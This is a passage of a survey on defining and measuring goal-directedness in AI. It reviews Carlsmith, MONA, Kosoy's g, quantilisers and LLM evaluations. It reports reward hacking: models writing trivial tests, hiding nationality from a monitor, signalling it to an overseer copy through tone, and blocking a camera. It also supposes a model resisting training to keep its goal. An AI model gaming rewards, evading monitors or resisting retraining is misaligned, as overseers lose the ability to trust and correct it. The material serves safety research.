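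Carlsmith expects beyond-episode goals mainly because goals don't normally come with time limits. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still want the problem solved when the time is up. A model that collects gold coins for ten minutes at a time gets the same reward whether it wants coins now or coins forever, as long as it never has to choose between them. Even if a model learns a time limit, it may measure that limit in words or simulated steps, which need not correspond to a fixed amount of calendar time.

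A model might also begin with a jumble of impulses and settle on a very long-term goal when it reflects on what it really wants. Some people have done this, but Carlsmith doesn't think their example is much evidence about AI. Many people never reflect like this, and those who do often still choose short-term goals. He suspects that AI researchers who care deeply about the far future too readily assume that any rational mind would come to agree with them.

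Training never directly rewards a beyond-episode goal, and it penalises one that reduces reward within the episode. A maths model given five minutes to solve a problem will get a low score if it spends them writing a letter urging humanity to solve it within a century. Developers can make such conflicts more common by offering a coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalising it for accepting. This works best before the model recognises that it is in training. After that, a model whose goal is to collect coins forever may refuse the offer so that training doesn't change its goal.

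Training might also extend a goal's time horizon because a schemer would score well. Carlsmith is doubtful, because training changes a network in tiny steps and each step would have to improve the score. Intuitively, no tiny change to a man's brain would make him work for the distant future instead of wanting to spend time with his family. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the possibility out on the basis of such intuitions, since people have also found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

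How far ahead a goal-directed system must look depends partly on how it is built. Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that training could replace the goal and leave the rest alone. It is "messy" if it comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb. In a messy system, instilling a longer-term goal might require changing many of these at once. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere in between.

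He expects longer episodes to make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion, but it may teach the model to think about distant consequences. He also considers rewarding a model immediately for actions that its supervisors expect to have good results later, such as those likely to raise a company's profits over several years. This might give the model a long-term goal, but possibly the wrong one, because supervisors may correctly predict the profits but not the harm done along the way. These arguments rest mostly on thought experiments and don't establish how common beyond-episode goals would be.

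### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reward in a safety method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high rewards later. MONA sets the discount factor to 0 and adds a score for how useful an action looks. In situation *s*, training favours the action *a* with the highest

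*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *A* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must judge the action without seeing what it actually leads to.

In the corridor, a robot with γ = 0 takes the battery. If an overseer who can see the charger adds 2 points for every step to the right, the same robot walks to the charger, even though it still values nothing beyond its next step. It gets there because the overseer has looked ahead for it.

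Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. The first two used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

- In a programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training led to very easy tests and programs that scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA's programs earned less reward in training and did better on the good tests.
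- In a loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality 100 per cent of the time. Over five runs, the ordinary model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor almost never detected any mention of it. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality.
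- In a small grid, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, minus 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the run when it saw a block go in. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera's view with one block and then score with both, but the MONA agent did not.

The loan result is weak evidence that the monitor taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

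MONA needs an overseer whose approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the trained model learned to pass applicants' nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries. MONA also can't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect. A model can still gain by persuading its overseer that a bad action is good.

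The drawback is that a MONA system will rarely discover a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later saw it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. In theory, the method loses no performance if the overseer's estimates are perfect, but real overseers' estimates never are. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

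Looking further ahead doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step problem in which an agent that considers only its next reward scores 91 points, the most possible. An agent that considers two steps scores −91, because the path that looks better over two steps is much worse on the third. Only an agent that looks all the way to the end is certain to choose the best path.

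MONA removes a reason for training to produce long-term strategies, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system will have only short-term goals. Language models trained to predict one word at a time, for example, can still write coherent paragraphs. Carlsmith's concern about rewarding expected results also applies, since a model that keeps earning approval for actions that help later might come to value the later results themselves. The tasks Farquhar and colleagues gave their language models were too short to show whether this happens.

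## How efficient a goal-directed system must be

The planner and the stumbler both always reach the charger, but from cell 4 the planner needs three steps and the stumbler averages about six. The stumbler takes three steps towards the charger for every step away from it, so it gains half a cell per step on average and needs about six steps to gain three cells. (The left wall limits how far the robot can stray, which lowers the average slightly, to 5.96.) In the 2021 review's terms, the two robots have the same ideal accomplishment but differ in efficiency. The fifth criterion therefore requires a definition to rank the planner higher.

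Some goals, such as collecting as many coins as possible, are never finished. For these, the review describes the same split in terms of regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best possible one. Ideal accomplishment depends on how small the system's regret could be, and efficiency on how small it actually is.

In the corridor, ideal accomplishment hardly distinguishes between robots at all. The following averages take the left wall into account:

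| Chance that a step goes away from the charger | Average number of steps from cell 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 (planner) | 3 |
| 1/4 (stumbler) | 6 |
| 1/2 (random steps) | 30 |
| 3/4 | 2,100 |

All four robots are certain to reach the charger eventually, even though the third has no preference for either direction and the fourth looks as if it is trying to stay away. A robot's arrival is therefore poor evidence that it was heading for the charger, unless it arrives quickly.

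The review found that behavioural accounts generally treat efficiency as a sign of goal-directedness. Dennett's intentional stance assumes rationality, so every wasted step makes a system harder to predict from its goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure works the same way, and the stumbler scored less than a fifth of what the planner did. Structural accounts don't mention efficiency, but they rely on processes such as planning, which tend to produce it.

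How well a system achieves its goal matters less on these accounts. In Dennett's view, a bad chess player wants to win as much as a good one but has different beliefs about the game. A behavioural account requires only enough competence for the goal to be evident from the system's behaviour, since a very weak player might seem to want to lose. Research on inferring goals suggests that this minimum can be fairly low. For example, an algorithm by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumes only that the system plans with limited resources, yet it could often identify which of a few possible goals the system had.

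But efficiency also depends on ability. If the stumbler's motors slip one time in four, it may be trying as hard as the planner. A definition based only on speed would still rank it lower.

### Shimi's "focus"

Shimi had tried to separate trying from ability before the review came out. He first observed that we can't define a goal-directed system as one with the best possible policy for some simple reward. AlphaGo was surely trying to win, but its policy was not the best possible, since later programs played better.

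He therefore proposed a property called focus, which compares a system with learners of every level of skill:

1. Choose a goal and turn it into a reward.
2. Run reinforcement learning on this reward many times, with different amounts of training and other resources, and collect the resulting policies.
3. Measure the distance between the system's policy and the nearest policy in the collection. The smaller the distance, the more focused the system is on the goal.

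Shimi suggested SARSA as one learning method. In its simplest form, it keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, and after each step it updates the entry for the action just taken. SARSA learners usually explore by sometimes acting at random. In the corridor, a fully trained learner that picks a random direction half the time and the best direction otherwise will step the wrong way one time in four, just as the stumbler does. If the collection includes this learner, the stumbler is perfectly focused on the charger even though it takes twice as long as the planner.

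However, the collection can't include everything. A learner with almost no training still acts on whatever values its table started with, so it could have nearly any policy. Unless we require a minimum amount of training, every system will count as focused on every goal.

Shah agreed that goal-directedness should not require full competence, but he objected that the policies in the collection generalise badly. A SARSA table doesn't generalise at all, because correcting the entry for one situation leaves the others unchanged. If the learners have trained only with the charger in cell 7, the planner's policy may be further from those in the collection because it can find a relocated charger. A system could then score lower on focus because it generalises well.

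Giving the learners enough training to visit every situation causes the opposite problem. Shah imagined wanting to eat sweet things and trying an unfamiliar fruit that turned out to be bitter. Learners that had already tried every fruit would have avoided it. Compared with them, Shah would seem less directed at sweet things, even though he simply didn't know how the fruit tasted.

Shimi thought this example was exactly right, though rare mistakes of this kind would barely reduce a system's focus. He had hoped to include all possible learning methods, because some build a model of the environment and generalise better. But that would also include methods that output one particular policy when given one particular goal and otherwise learn normally. Such methods could make any policy count as focused on any goal. Shimi accepted that ruling them out was the main difficulty, and he began to doubt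 whether reinforcement learning was the right starting point.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's definition measures how much information a policy must contain beyond the goal it serves, and it doesn't need a collection of learners. A goal here consists of a utility function *U* and a prior ζ, which assigns probabilities to the environments the system might be in.

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is some such goal for which every policy π′ that does at least as well,

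E<sub>ζπ′</sub>[*U*] ≥ E<sub>ζπ</sub>[*U*],

has a description length of at least

*K*(π′) ≥ D<sub>KL</sub>(ζ<sub>0</sub> ‖ ζ) + *K*(*U*) + *g*.

The first two terms on the right are the number of bits needed to specify the goal. *K*(*U*) is the description length of the utility function *U*. D<sub>KL</sub>(ζ<sub>0</sub> ‖ ζ) measures how far the prior ζ departs from the Solomonoff prior ζ<sub>0</sub>, which covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

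Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify a goal, and the shortest policy that does at least as well as the system's own takes 120 bits. For this goal, *g* is 120 − 20 = 100. If a 60-bit policy did just as well, *g* would be 40, even though the system would be the same.

This definition deals with Shah's argument that every system maximises some utility function, because a function that only rewards a system for following its own policy gives a *g* close to zero. *g* is also close to zero if we invent a prior under which any departure from the policy leads to disaster, because the prior then encodes the policy.

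A high *g* requires a difficult goal. In the calculation for *Agents and Devices*, "always step right" took 10 bits and "get to the charger" took 12. With the charger in cell 7, no policy does better than always stepping right, so *g* for this goal is at most 10 − 12 = −2, even before we count the bits for the prior. The planner's routine for finding shortest paths doesn't raise its score, because a much simpler robot does equally well. A value this small means little in itself, since changing the programming language can shift *g* by a fixed amount that may be larger than 2. But the example does show that a robot can be as efficient as possible and still have almost no goal-directed intelligence.

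Kosoy proves that if two policies have the same goal, the one with the higher *g* has the higher expected utility. For the proof, let *c* be the cost of the goal, and let *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> be the highest values of *g* that policies π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> reach for it, with *g*<sub>1</sub> greater than *g*<sub>2</sub>.

1. By the definition, every policy that does at least as well as π<sub>1</sub> has a description length of at least *c* + *g*<sub>1</sub>.
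2. π<sub>2</sub> does not reach *g*<sub>1</sub>, so some policy π does at least as well as π<sub>2</sub> and is shorter than *c* + *g*<sub>1</sub>.
3. By step 1, π is too short to do as well as π<sub>1</sub>. Therefore π<sub>2</sub> does no better than π, and π does worse than π<sub>1</sub>.

For example, if the goal is 20 bits long and the two systems have values of 100 and 60, every policy that matches the first system takes at least 120 bits, while at least one 80-bit policy matches the second.

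According to the review, Kosoy's definition fits the efficiency criterion completely. This is right as long as the utility function rewards speed, for example by subtracting a point for every step. Even then, doing better may not raise *g*, though it never lowers it. The planner does better than the stumbler, but the two robots get the same score if no program shorter than "always step right" can do at least as well as the stumbler.

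Kosoy at first doubted that description length alone could work, because "the best policy for this goal" is a description hardly longer than the goal itself. If a general planning program can compute the best policy from the goal, *g* can't be much greater than that program's length. The same short program limited the odds in favour of an agent in *Agents and Devices*. Kosoy then realised that this limit on *g* disappears for the Solomonoff prior, because no program can compute the best policy for it. A policy that no computable policy can match has infinite *g*. Kosoy calls such a policy perfectly goal-directed, but no computer could run it.

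For systems that computers can run, her original version is more useful. It also counts the time and memory needed to prepare and run a policy. It uses the logarithm of each time, so searching through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much to the total as storing *n* bits. A chess program that has to search through an enormous number of positions can have a high *g* even if its code is short, provided no policy with a lower total plays as well.

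A commenter on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of Kosoy's later research, had a similar worry about one of her newer measures. The commenter suggested that some very agentic programs might get low scores because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple.

Measuring *g* in practice would be difficult. Compressing a policy shows that it needs no more than a certain number of bits, but a high *g* requires that no shorter policy performs as well. There is no general way to establish this.

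### Quantilisers

If efficiency increases with goal-directedness, a deliberately inefficient system should be less goal-directed. Jessica Taylor proposed such a system in 2015, while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She was concerned about maximisers whose utility function leaves out something their operators care about. In her example, an AI that only has to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

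Taylor's alternative is the quantiliser, which chooses an action as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each of them.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best ones, down to the point where their total probability under γ is *q*.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

With *q* = 1, the quantiliser just imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

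MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduced the proposal, gives its main guarantee: relying on a 0.1-quantiliser has an expected cost at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantiliser the factor is 100, and in general it is 1/*q*. The reason is that the quantiliser discards some actions and shares out their probability among the rest, which makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. For any cost *C* that is never negative,

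E<sub>quantiliser</sub>[*C*] ≤ (1/*q*) · E<sub>γ</sub>[*C*].

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans a human might choose for a factory causes an accident costing $10 million, and that the other plans cost nothing. Imitating the human has an expected cost of $1,000. In the worst case, the disastrous plans are all among the top tenth by expected utility, because the utility function ignores accidents. A 0.1-quantiliser then chooses one of them with probability 1 in 1,000, at an expected cost of $10,000. A maximiser that ranks a disastrous plan first always chooses it, at a cost of $10 million.

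This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, so it is useful against side effects that the designers failed to foresee. Taylor also showed that quantilising is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. Systems that aim only for a good enough result could reach it by building a maximiser. Quantilising may avoid this problem, since a quantiliser is unlikely to build a maximiser if the base distribution makes doing so very improbable.

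The review describes quantilisers as an attempt to reduce efficiency while keeping ideal accomplishment. If a quantiliser running a paper clip factory still makes plenty of paper clips, it seems to be aiming at paper clips just as a maximiser would. Its lower efficiency would then make it safer but no less goal-directed. The review therefore suggests that efficiency may have more to do with the dangers of goal-directed systems than with goal-directedness itself.

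The case against the criterion is weaker than it looks, because a quantiliser keeps its ideal accomplishment only when good actions are fairly common in the base distribution. In the corridor, one in eight sequences of random steps begins with three steps right, so even a 0.1-quantiliser based on random steps always goes straight to the charger, as efficiently as the planner. But if only one in a million of the plans people would think of can cure a disease, a 0.1-quantiliser based on those plans chooses one that works at most once in 100,000 attempts. To succeed reliably, it would need a *q* of about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow a million times the base distribution's expected cost. On hard problems, therefore, the quantiliser loses ideal accomplishment as well as efficiency, which is a good reason to call it less goal-directed than a maximiser.

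According to MIRI, quantilisers also depend strongly on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition can weaken the guarantee because the limits for each decision multiply. A 0.1-quantiliser can make an action at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so if it makes ten decisions separately, a disastrous sequence of actions could become up to ten billion times as likely.

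### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, judged each system by its own abilities. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". If *R* is the return, a score for how well a policy does on a task, then

GD = (E[*R*<sub>actual</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>random</sub>]) / (E[*R*<sub>able</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>random</sub>]),

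where *R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's return, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the return from random actions, and *R*<sub>able</sub> is the best return possible with the model's abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly. One that does no better than chance scores 0.

The stumbler's score depends on what we count as an ability. If the return is minus the number of steps, random steps get −30 and the stumbler gets about −6. If the robot could have stepped the right way every time, *R*<sub>able</sub> is −3 and its score is 24/27, or about 0.89. If its motors slip one time in four whatever it does, *R*<sub>able</sub> is also −6 and its score is 1. Its policy is the same in both cases, so we have to determine its abilities separately.

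Everitt and colleagues did this by dividing larger tasks into parts and testing the models on each part separately. The tasks involved toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
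| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and also build the towers, despite random disturbances and distracting text | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
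| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All of the above |

For the first task, the researchers recorded each model's errors when it only had to estimate a height. They then simulated 10,000 cases in which an agent with errors of the same size chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If these simulated towers averaged 17 cm, towers of two random blocks averaged 15 cm, and the model's own towers averaged 16.5 cm, the model would have used three quarters of its ability and scored 0.75.

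Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were tested in March and April 2025, with each task run 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They still seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

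The models often fell short because they measured too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference far smaller than the typical error of about 1 cm. Measuring each block four times would have halved that error. In a run of the simpler Information Gathering task, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the highest possible tower.

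A model's goal-directedness could be higher or lower than its performance suggested. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on it for goal-directedness, because they built towers as well during the larger task as they did separately. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers on request but did no better than the other models on the larger task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

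Language models can also perform worse in longer conversations. To check whether this explained the results, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length was not the full explanation.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. This ranking also largely matched the results of a different test, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it stayed far below what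 its abilities allowed.

The method's main weakness is that the separate tests also require effort. A model that took only one measurement in every task would look as if it were bad at measuring but doing its best, and would get the top score for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in measurements supports this for the models they tested, but a model could still have been holding back in both cases.

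A low score may also reflect a conflict between goals. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and measuring a block twenty times conflicts with that. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals, which always weigh their goals against saving energy. The score still fairly measures how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions, but it is weak evidence of how goal-directed the model is overall. The researchers used only one kind of environment. They also left out models trained to reason at length, because those often made up the environment's replies. Such models are now common, so these results may not describe current systems well.

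*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem, that a system may fail consistently because it lacks ability and not because it lacks a goal. The researchers first gave a language model agent standard tests of ability, then changed its environment in controlled ways. The difficulty of the task affected the agent's behaviour, as did irrelevant cues that resembled goals. The agent coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same, and with tasks that required it to achieve one thing in order to achieve another.

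They also trained simple models, called probes, to detect information about the goal in the agent's internal activations before and after it reasoned about its next move. This could help explain a failure. If the agent goes the wrong way and no probe can find the goal's location in its activations, the agent may lack this information. If a probe does find the location, that explanation is less likely, although the agent may still be unable to use the information.

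## Where the criteria conflict and where they overlap

No corridor robot ranks above the planner on any of the five criteria, and as far as anyone can tell, none ranks below the twitcher. The order of the other two depends on the criterion. For explainability, the table uses MEG, a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that is higher when a goal better predicts a robot's decisions.

| Criterion | Planner | Rule-follower | Stumbler | Twitcher |
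|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goal space: does the robot have an allowed goal? | Yes, reaching the charger | Yes, being at the right end | Yes, reaching the charger | Only if twitching may be a goal |
| Explainability: MEG with the charger always on the right | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Explainability: MEG with the charger equally often at either end | 1.39 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Generalisation: does it find a relocated charger? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
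| Far-sightedness: how far does its goal extend? | To the end of the run | Unknown | To the end of the run | No further than the next step, if it has a goal |
| Efficiency: average steps from cell 4 to a charger in cell 7 | 3 | 3 | About 6 | Never arrives |

The rule-follower reaches the charger in half as many steps as the stumbler, so it ranks higher on efficiency. But only the stumbler finds the charger after someone moves it, so it ranks higher on generalisation. Either robot can rank higher on explainability, depending on whether the charger moved while we were watching. We can't tell what the rule-follower's timescale is, because a robot that valued only its next step to the right would behave identically.

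The 2021 review allowed for such cases by assuming that some levels of goal-directedness might not be comparable. It didn't examine how its tests conflict, so most of the conflicts below are inferences from the tests and from later work.

### Trying and failing

Morgan Rogers, who worked on the concept under Shimi's supervision, wanted goal-directedness to be mostly independent of competence. *Goal-directedness* shows that this independence is hard to combine with explainability. It compares the strong chess program Deep Blue with the much weaker Shallow Green. If Shallow Green loses more often than it wins, "it is trying to lose" may explain its results better than "it is trying to win".

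Suppose a chess program wants either to win or to lose, and gets the result it wants in nine games out of ten. After eight losses and two wins, the odds are more than 500,000 to 1 that it wants to lose. Looking at its moves would also help, since a program that wanted to lose could give away its queen, although a weak enough player does that too.

Rogers proposed adding the system's limitations to the explanation. If Shallow Green can look only two moves ahead and judges a position by counting the pieces, we should expect it to lose to Deep Blue even though it wants to win. False beliefs can also explain a failure. Shallow Green has memorised how to win certain endgames, but it treats its two knights as different pieces. If it reaches one of these endgames with the knight it didn't memorise, it doesn't recognise the position and may lose. Similarly, the mouse in the mousetrap may have wanted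 the cheese and overestimated its chances of getting out.

Rogers's scheme treats perfect rationality as the default, so each departure from it makes an explanation longer. A weak player therefore needs a longer explanation than a strong one with the same goal. If we prefer shorter explanations, the weak player's goal explains its behaviour less well, so competence affects the result after all.

A more serious problem is that the limitations can take over the whole explanation. Rogers cites an argument by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that we can explain the same behaviour in at least three ways:

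- The system wants something and chooses the best actions for getting it.
- It wants the exact opposite and always chooses the worst actions for getting that.
- It always follows the same policy, whatever it wants.

These explanations fit equally well and have nearly the same description length. Rogers conjectured that we could fit almost any behaviour by complicating just one part of an explanation (the system's picture of the world, its goal, its knowledge or its reasoning). If this is right, finding one good explanation that mentions a goal is very weak evidence that the system has one. We would have to compare whole classes of explanations while limiting how complicated each part may be.

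### What the observer knows

Once an engineer has read the planner's program, she can predict every step from it, so knowing the robot's goal no longer improves her predictions. By the explainability criterion, the planner is now less goal-directed, even though the planner itself has not changed. It still finds relocated chargers and still needs three steps from cell 4.

New information can also make a system seem more goal-directed. Suppose a robot picks up some of the balls on a floor and leaves others that look the same. Its choices seem random until someone discovers that it takes only the magnetic ones. The robot's behaviour hasn't changed, but observers can now predict it from a simple goal.

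*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* suggests treating behaviour and mechanism as two separate questions. It draws a comparison with finite automata, simple abstract machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol, while a nondeterministic one may have several. A deterministic automaton that emulates a nondeterministic one is nondeterministic in its behaviour but deterministic in its mechanism. Similarly, a system could behave as if it had a goal without having one in its mechanism.

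This removes the contradiction for definitions that use only one of the two descriptions. The explainability test needs both, because it compares how well they predict. We could make the test independent of the observer by comparing the goal with the best mechanistic explanation that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. But then we might never know the result, since no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given behaviour.

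### Distant goals and complicated goals

Looking far ahead can make a system's goal harder to identify. A robot might have one of twenty equally likely errands, each requiring a full battery. Whichever errand it has, it first takes three steps to the charger. An observer who knows the possible errands could predict those steps perfectly, but would still give each errand a probability of 5 per cent after seeing them. Going to the charger is an instrumental subgoal, and the final goal stays hidden for as long as the robot's actions would be the same for every errand.

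The explanation "it wants to charge its battery" also predicts the first three steps, and it is shorter than any explanation that also mentions an errand. A simplicity prior therefore favours the nearer goal. MEG has no such prior but also tends to favour the nearer goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system that affects a distant outcome only through intermediate variables is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. A definition that does well on explainability may therefore make a far-sighted system look short-sighted until the later parts of its plan begin.

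Simplicity also penalizes complicated goals such as human well-being, which Shah thought should count as a goal. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe human well-being and 100 bits to describe a crude substitute, such as how often people smile. Under a simplicity prior, the substitute starts 9,900 bits ahead. If well-being makes each of the system's decisions twice as probable as the substitute does, it gains one bit per decision and catches up after 9,900 decisions. But only decisions where the two goals lead to different predictions count, and these may be rare.

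This disadvantage has a fixed size. A utility function that simply lists a system's past actions can never overcome its disadvantage, because it grows with every action it covers. Simplicity can therefore exclude Shah's artificial utility functions and still admit human well-being in the long run, but over a short period of observation it will usually favor the substitute.

### Two kinds of efficiency

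"Efficient" has a different meaning in the review than in psychology. Under the review's fifth criterion, a system is efficient if it moves quickly towards its goal. When Dolan and Dayan call habits efficient, they mean that habits require little computation. In their survey, goal-directed control requires more computation because the animal has to think about what its actions will lead to, but it is also more flexible.

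With the charger in cell 7, the planner and the rule-follower are equally efficient in the first sense, but the rule-follower is more efficient in the second because it computes nothing. If each step takes one second and the planner needs another second to plan it, the planner arrives after six seconds and the rule-follower after three. A definition that measured efficiency by elapsed time would rank the rule-follower higher because it does not consider where it is going.

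The planner's extra work helps only when the charger may be somewhere else. If the charger is at each end equally often, the rule-follower fails to reach it in half the runs. The fifth criterion is therefore compatible with the psychological research if it counts the steps a system takes and ignores the effort of choosing them. This distinction may be hard to draw for a program that spends nearly all its time computing rather than acting.

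### Where two tests measure the same thing

The first two criteria overlap if a good explanation has to be short. As the review points out, a utility function that encodes a system's whole behaviour is then no better than a mechanistic explanation, so requiring a better explanation already restricts the goal space. A measure that doesn't reward simplicity, such as MEG, needs a separate restriction.

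Generalisation overlaps with ideal accomplishment, which is how far a system can get towards its goal at all. The review's final wording of the fifth test describes ideal accomplishment as being able to accomplish the goal in many contexts, which is very close to generalisation. Yet the review says that generalisation should increase with goal-directedness, while ideal accomplishment should matter only up to a minimum. Read literally, the two tests set conflicting requirements for nearly the same quantity.

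One way to separate them, proposed in a footnote in the review, is to distinguish the ability to adapt from the ability to win. A chess player can adapt her plans sensibly to every opponent and still lose every game. This distinction works for chess, but a test of generalisation has to detect adaptation, and the easiest way to do that is to check whether the system still reaches its goal. Moving the charger in the corridor was a test of this kind.

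### How four proposals score

The review applied its tests to four proposals: Dennett's intentional stance, the version of it based on utility maximisation, Ngo's list of six traits, and Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence, *g*. Kosoy's *g* measures how much information a policy must contain beyond the goal it serves.

| Proposal | Restricted goal space | Explainability | Generalisation | Far-sightedness | Efficiency |
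|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Poor, because it doesn't define goals | Strong | Good | Not addressed | Good |
| Utility-based version | Good, if explanations must be simple | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Not scored separately |
| Ngo's six traits | Promising but hard to evaluate | Good | Good, given competence | Explicitly required | Should follow from the traits |
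| Kosoy's *g* | Goals are defined, but no verdict | Clear only when *g* is infinite | Good | Not addressed | Fits completely |

Shah judged the intentional stance more favourably in his summary. He thought it does restrict the goal space, because many possible functions are too complicated to explain behaviour better than the alternatives. This is right if better explanations have to be simpler, but Dennett never settled what makes an explanation better. Shah also thought the stance could easily be extended to include far-sightedness.

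He rated the utility-based version highly on all five criteria, which seems too generous on far-sightedness. A robot that takes a nearby battery because it heavily discounts later rewards is also maximising a utility function, and that maximisation may well be the best explanation of its behaviour.

Kosoy's definition gets its marks on generalisation and efficiency for almost the same reason. The review interprets generalisation under her definition as achieving high expected utility for a fixed goal, and judges efficiency by her theorem that, of two policies with the same goal, the one with the higher *g* has the higher expected utility. The review also raises a doubt about explainability that the theorem doesn't resolve. One would expect a policy that is easy to explain by its goal to have a short description, but *g* only sets a minimum length, so the policy could become more complicated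 as *g* rises.

The review concluded that the utility-based version and Kosoy's definition were the most promising proposals, even though Ngo's list does well on most of the tests and is the only one that requires far-sightedness. It objected that Ngo describes how goal-directedness emerges and says less about how a goal-directed system will behave. Ngo replied that describing how it emerges was more useful for now, since nobody had an artificial general intelligence whose behaviour they could study. Shimi thought researchers should first find a definition they could check in a given system and then ask how training produces the property. Ngo considered both approaches incomplete and expected definitions and examples to improve together.

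### Can one number represent goal-directedness?

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* analyses goal-directedness as a continuum from simple dynamical systems to living things and current AI. To give each system a number on that continuum, we first have to decide how much generalisation matters compared with efficiency, because the rule-follower and the stumbler have no fixed order until we do.

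Existing measures already reflect different choices of this kind. On MEG, the stumbler gets less than a fifth of the planner's score. On the measure by Everitt and colleagues, which compares a system's results with what its abilities allow, the stumbler gets 0.89 or 1, depending on whether it could have avoided its wrong steps. Each score is correct for what it measures. As Rajcic and Søgaard argue, a score indicates how well a formal model fits a system, so different models may produce different scores.

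Soon after the review, Shimi proposed using several numbers instead, which he called "behavioral sufficient statistics". Computing them requires knowing everything a system would do in a large but finite collection of environments. He left working out the same things from the inside of a real system for later. In his definition, a goal specifies which states to reach in each environment, and its description must be shorter than the system's program. Each goal gets four numbers between 0 and 1.

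- Complexity is 1 − 1/*K*(*g*), where *K*(*g*) is the description length of the goal. (Here *g* stands for a goal and not for Kosoy's measure.) A goal of 10 bits scores 0.9 and a goal of 100 bits scores 0.99.
- Generalisation is the share of starting points from which the system reaches the goal, averaged over the environments. Starting points from which nobody could reach it don't count, and there is a deduction for goals that a system would soon reach by acting at random.
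- Efficiency is the number of steps the best policy needs divided by the number the system takes. This average covers only the cases in which the system reaches the goal.
- Explainability depends on how closely the system's actions match those favoured by a policy that has learned to pursue the goal. That policy need not be perfect, but it must do considerably better than chance.

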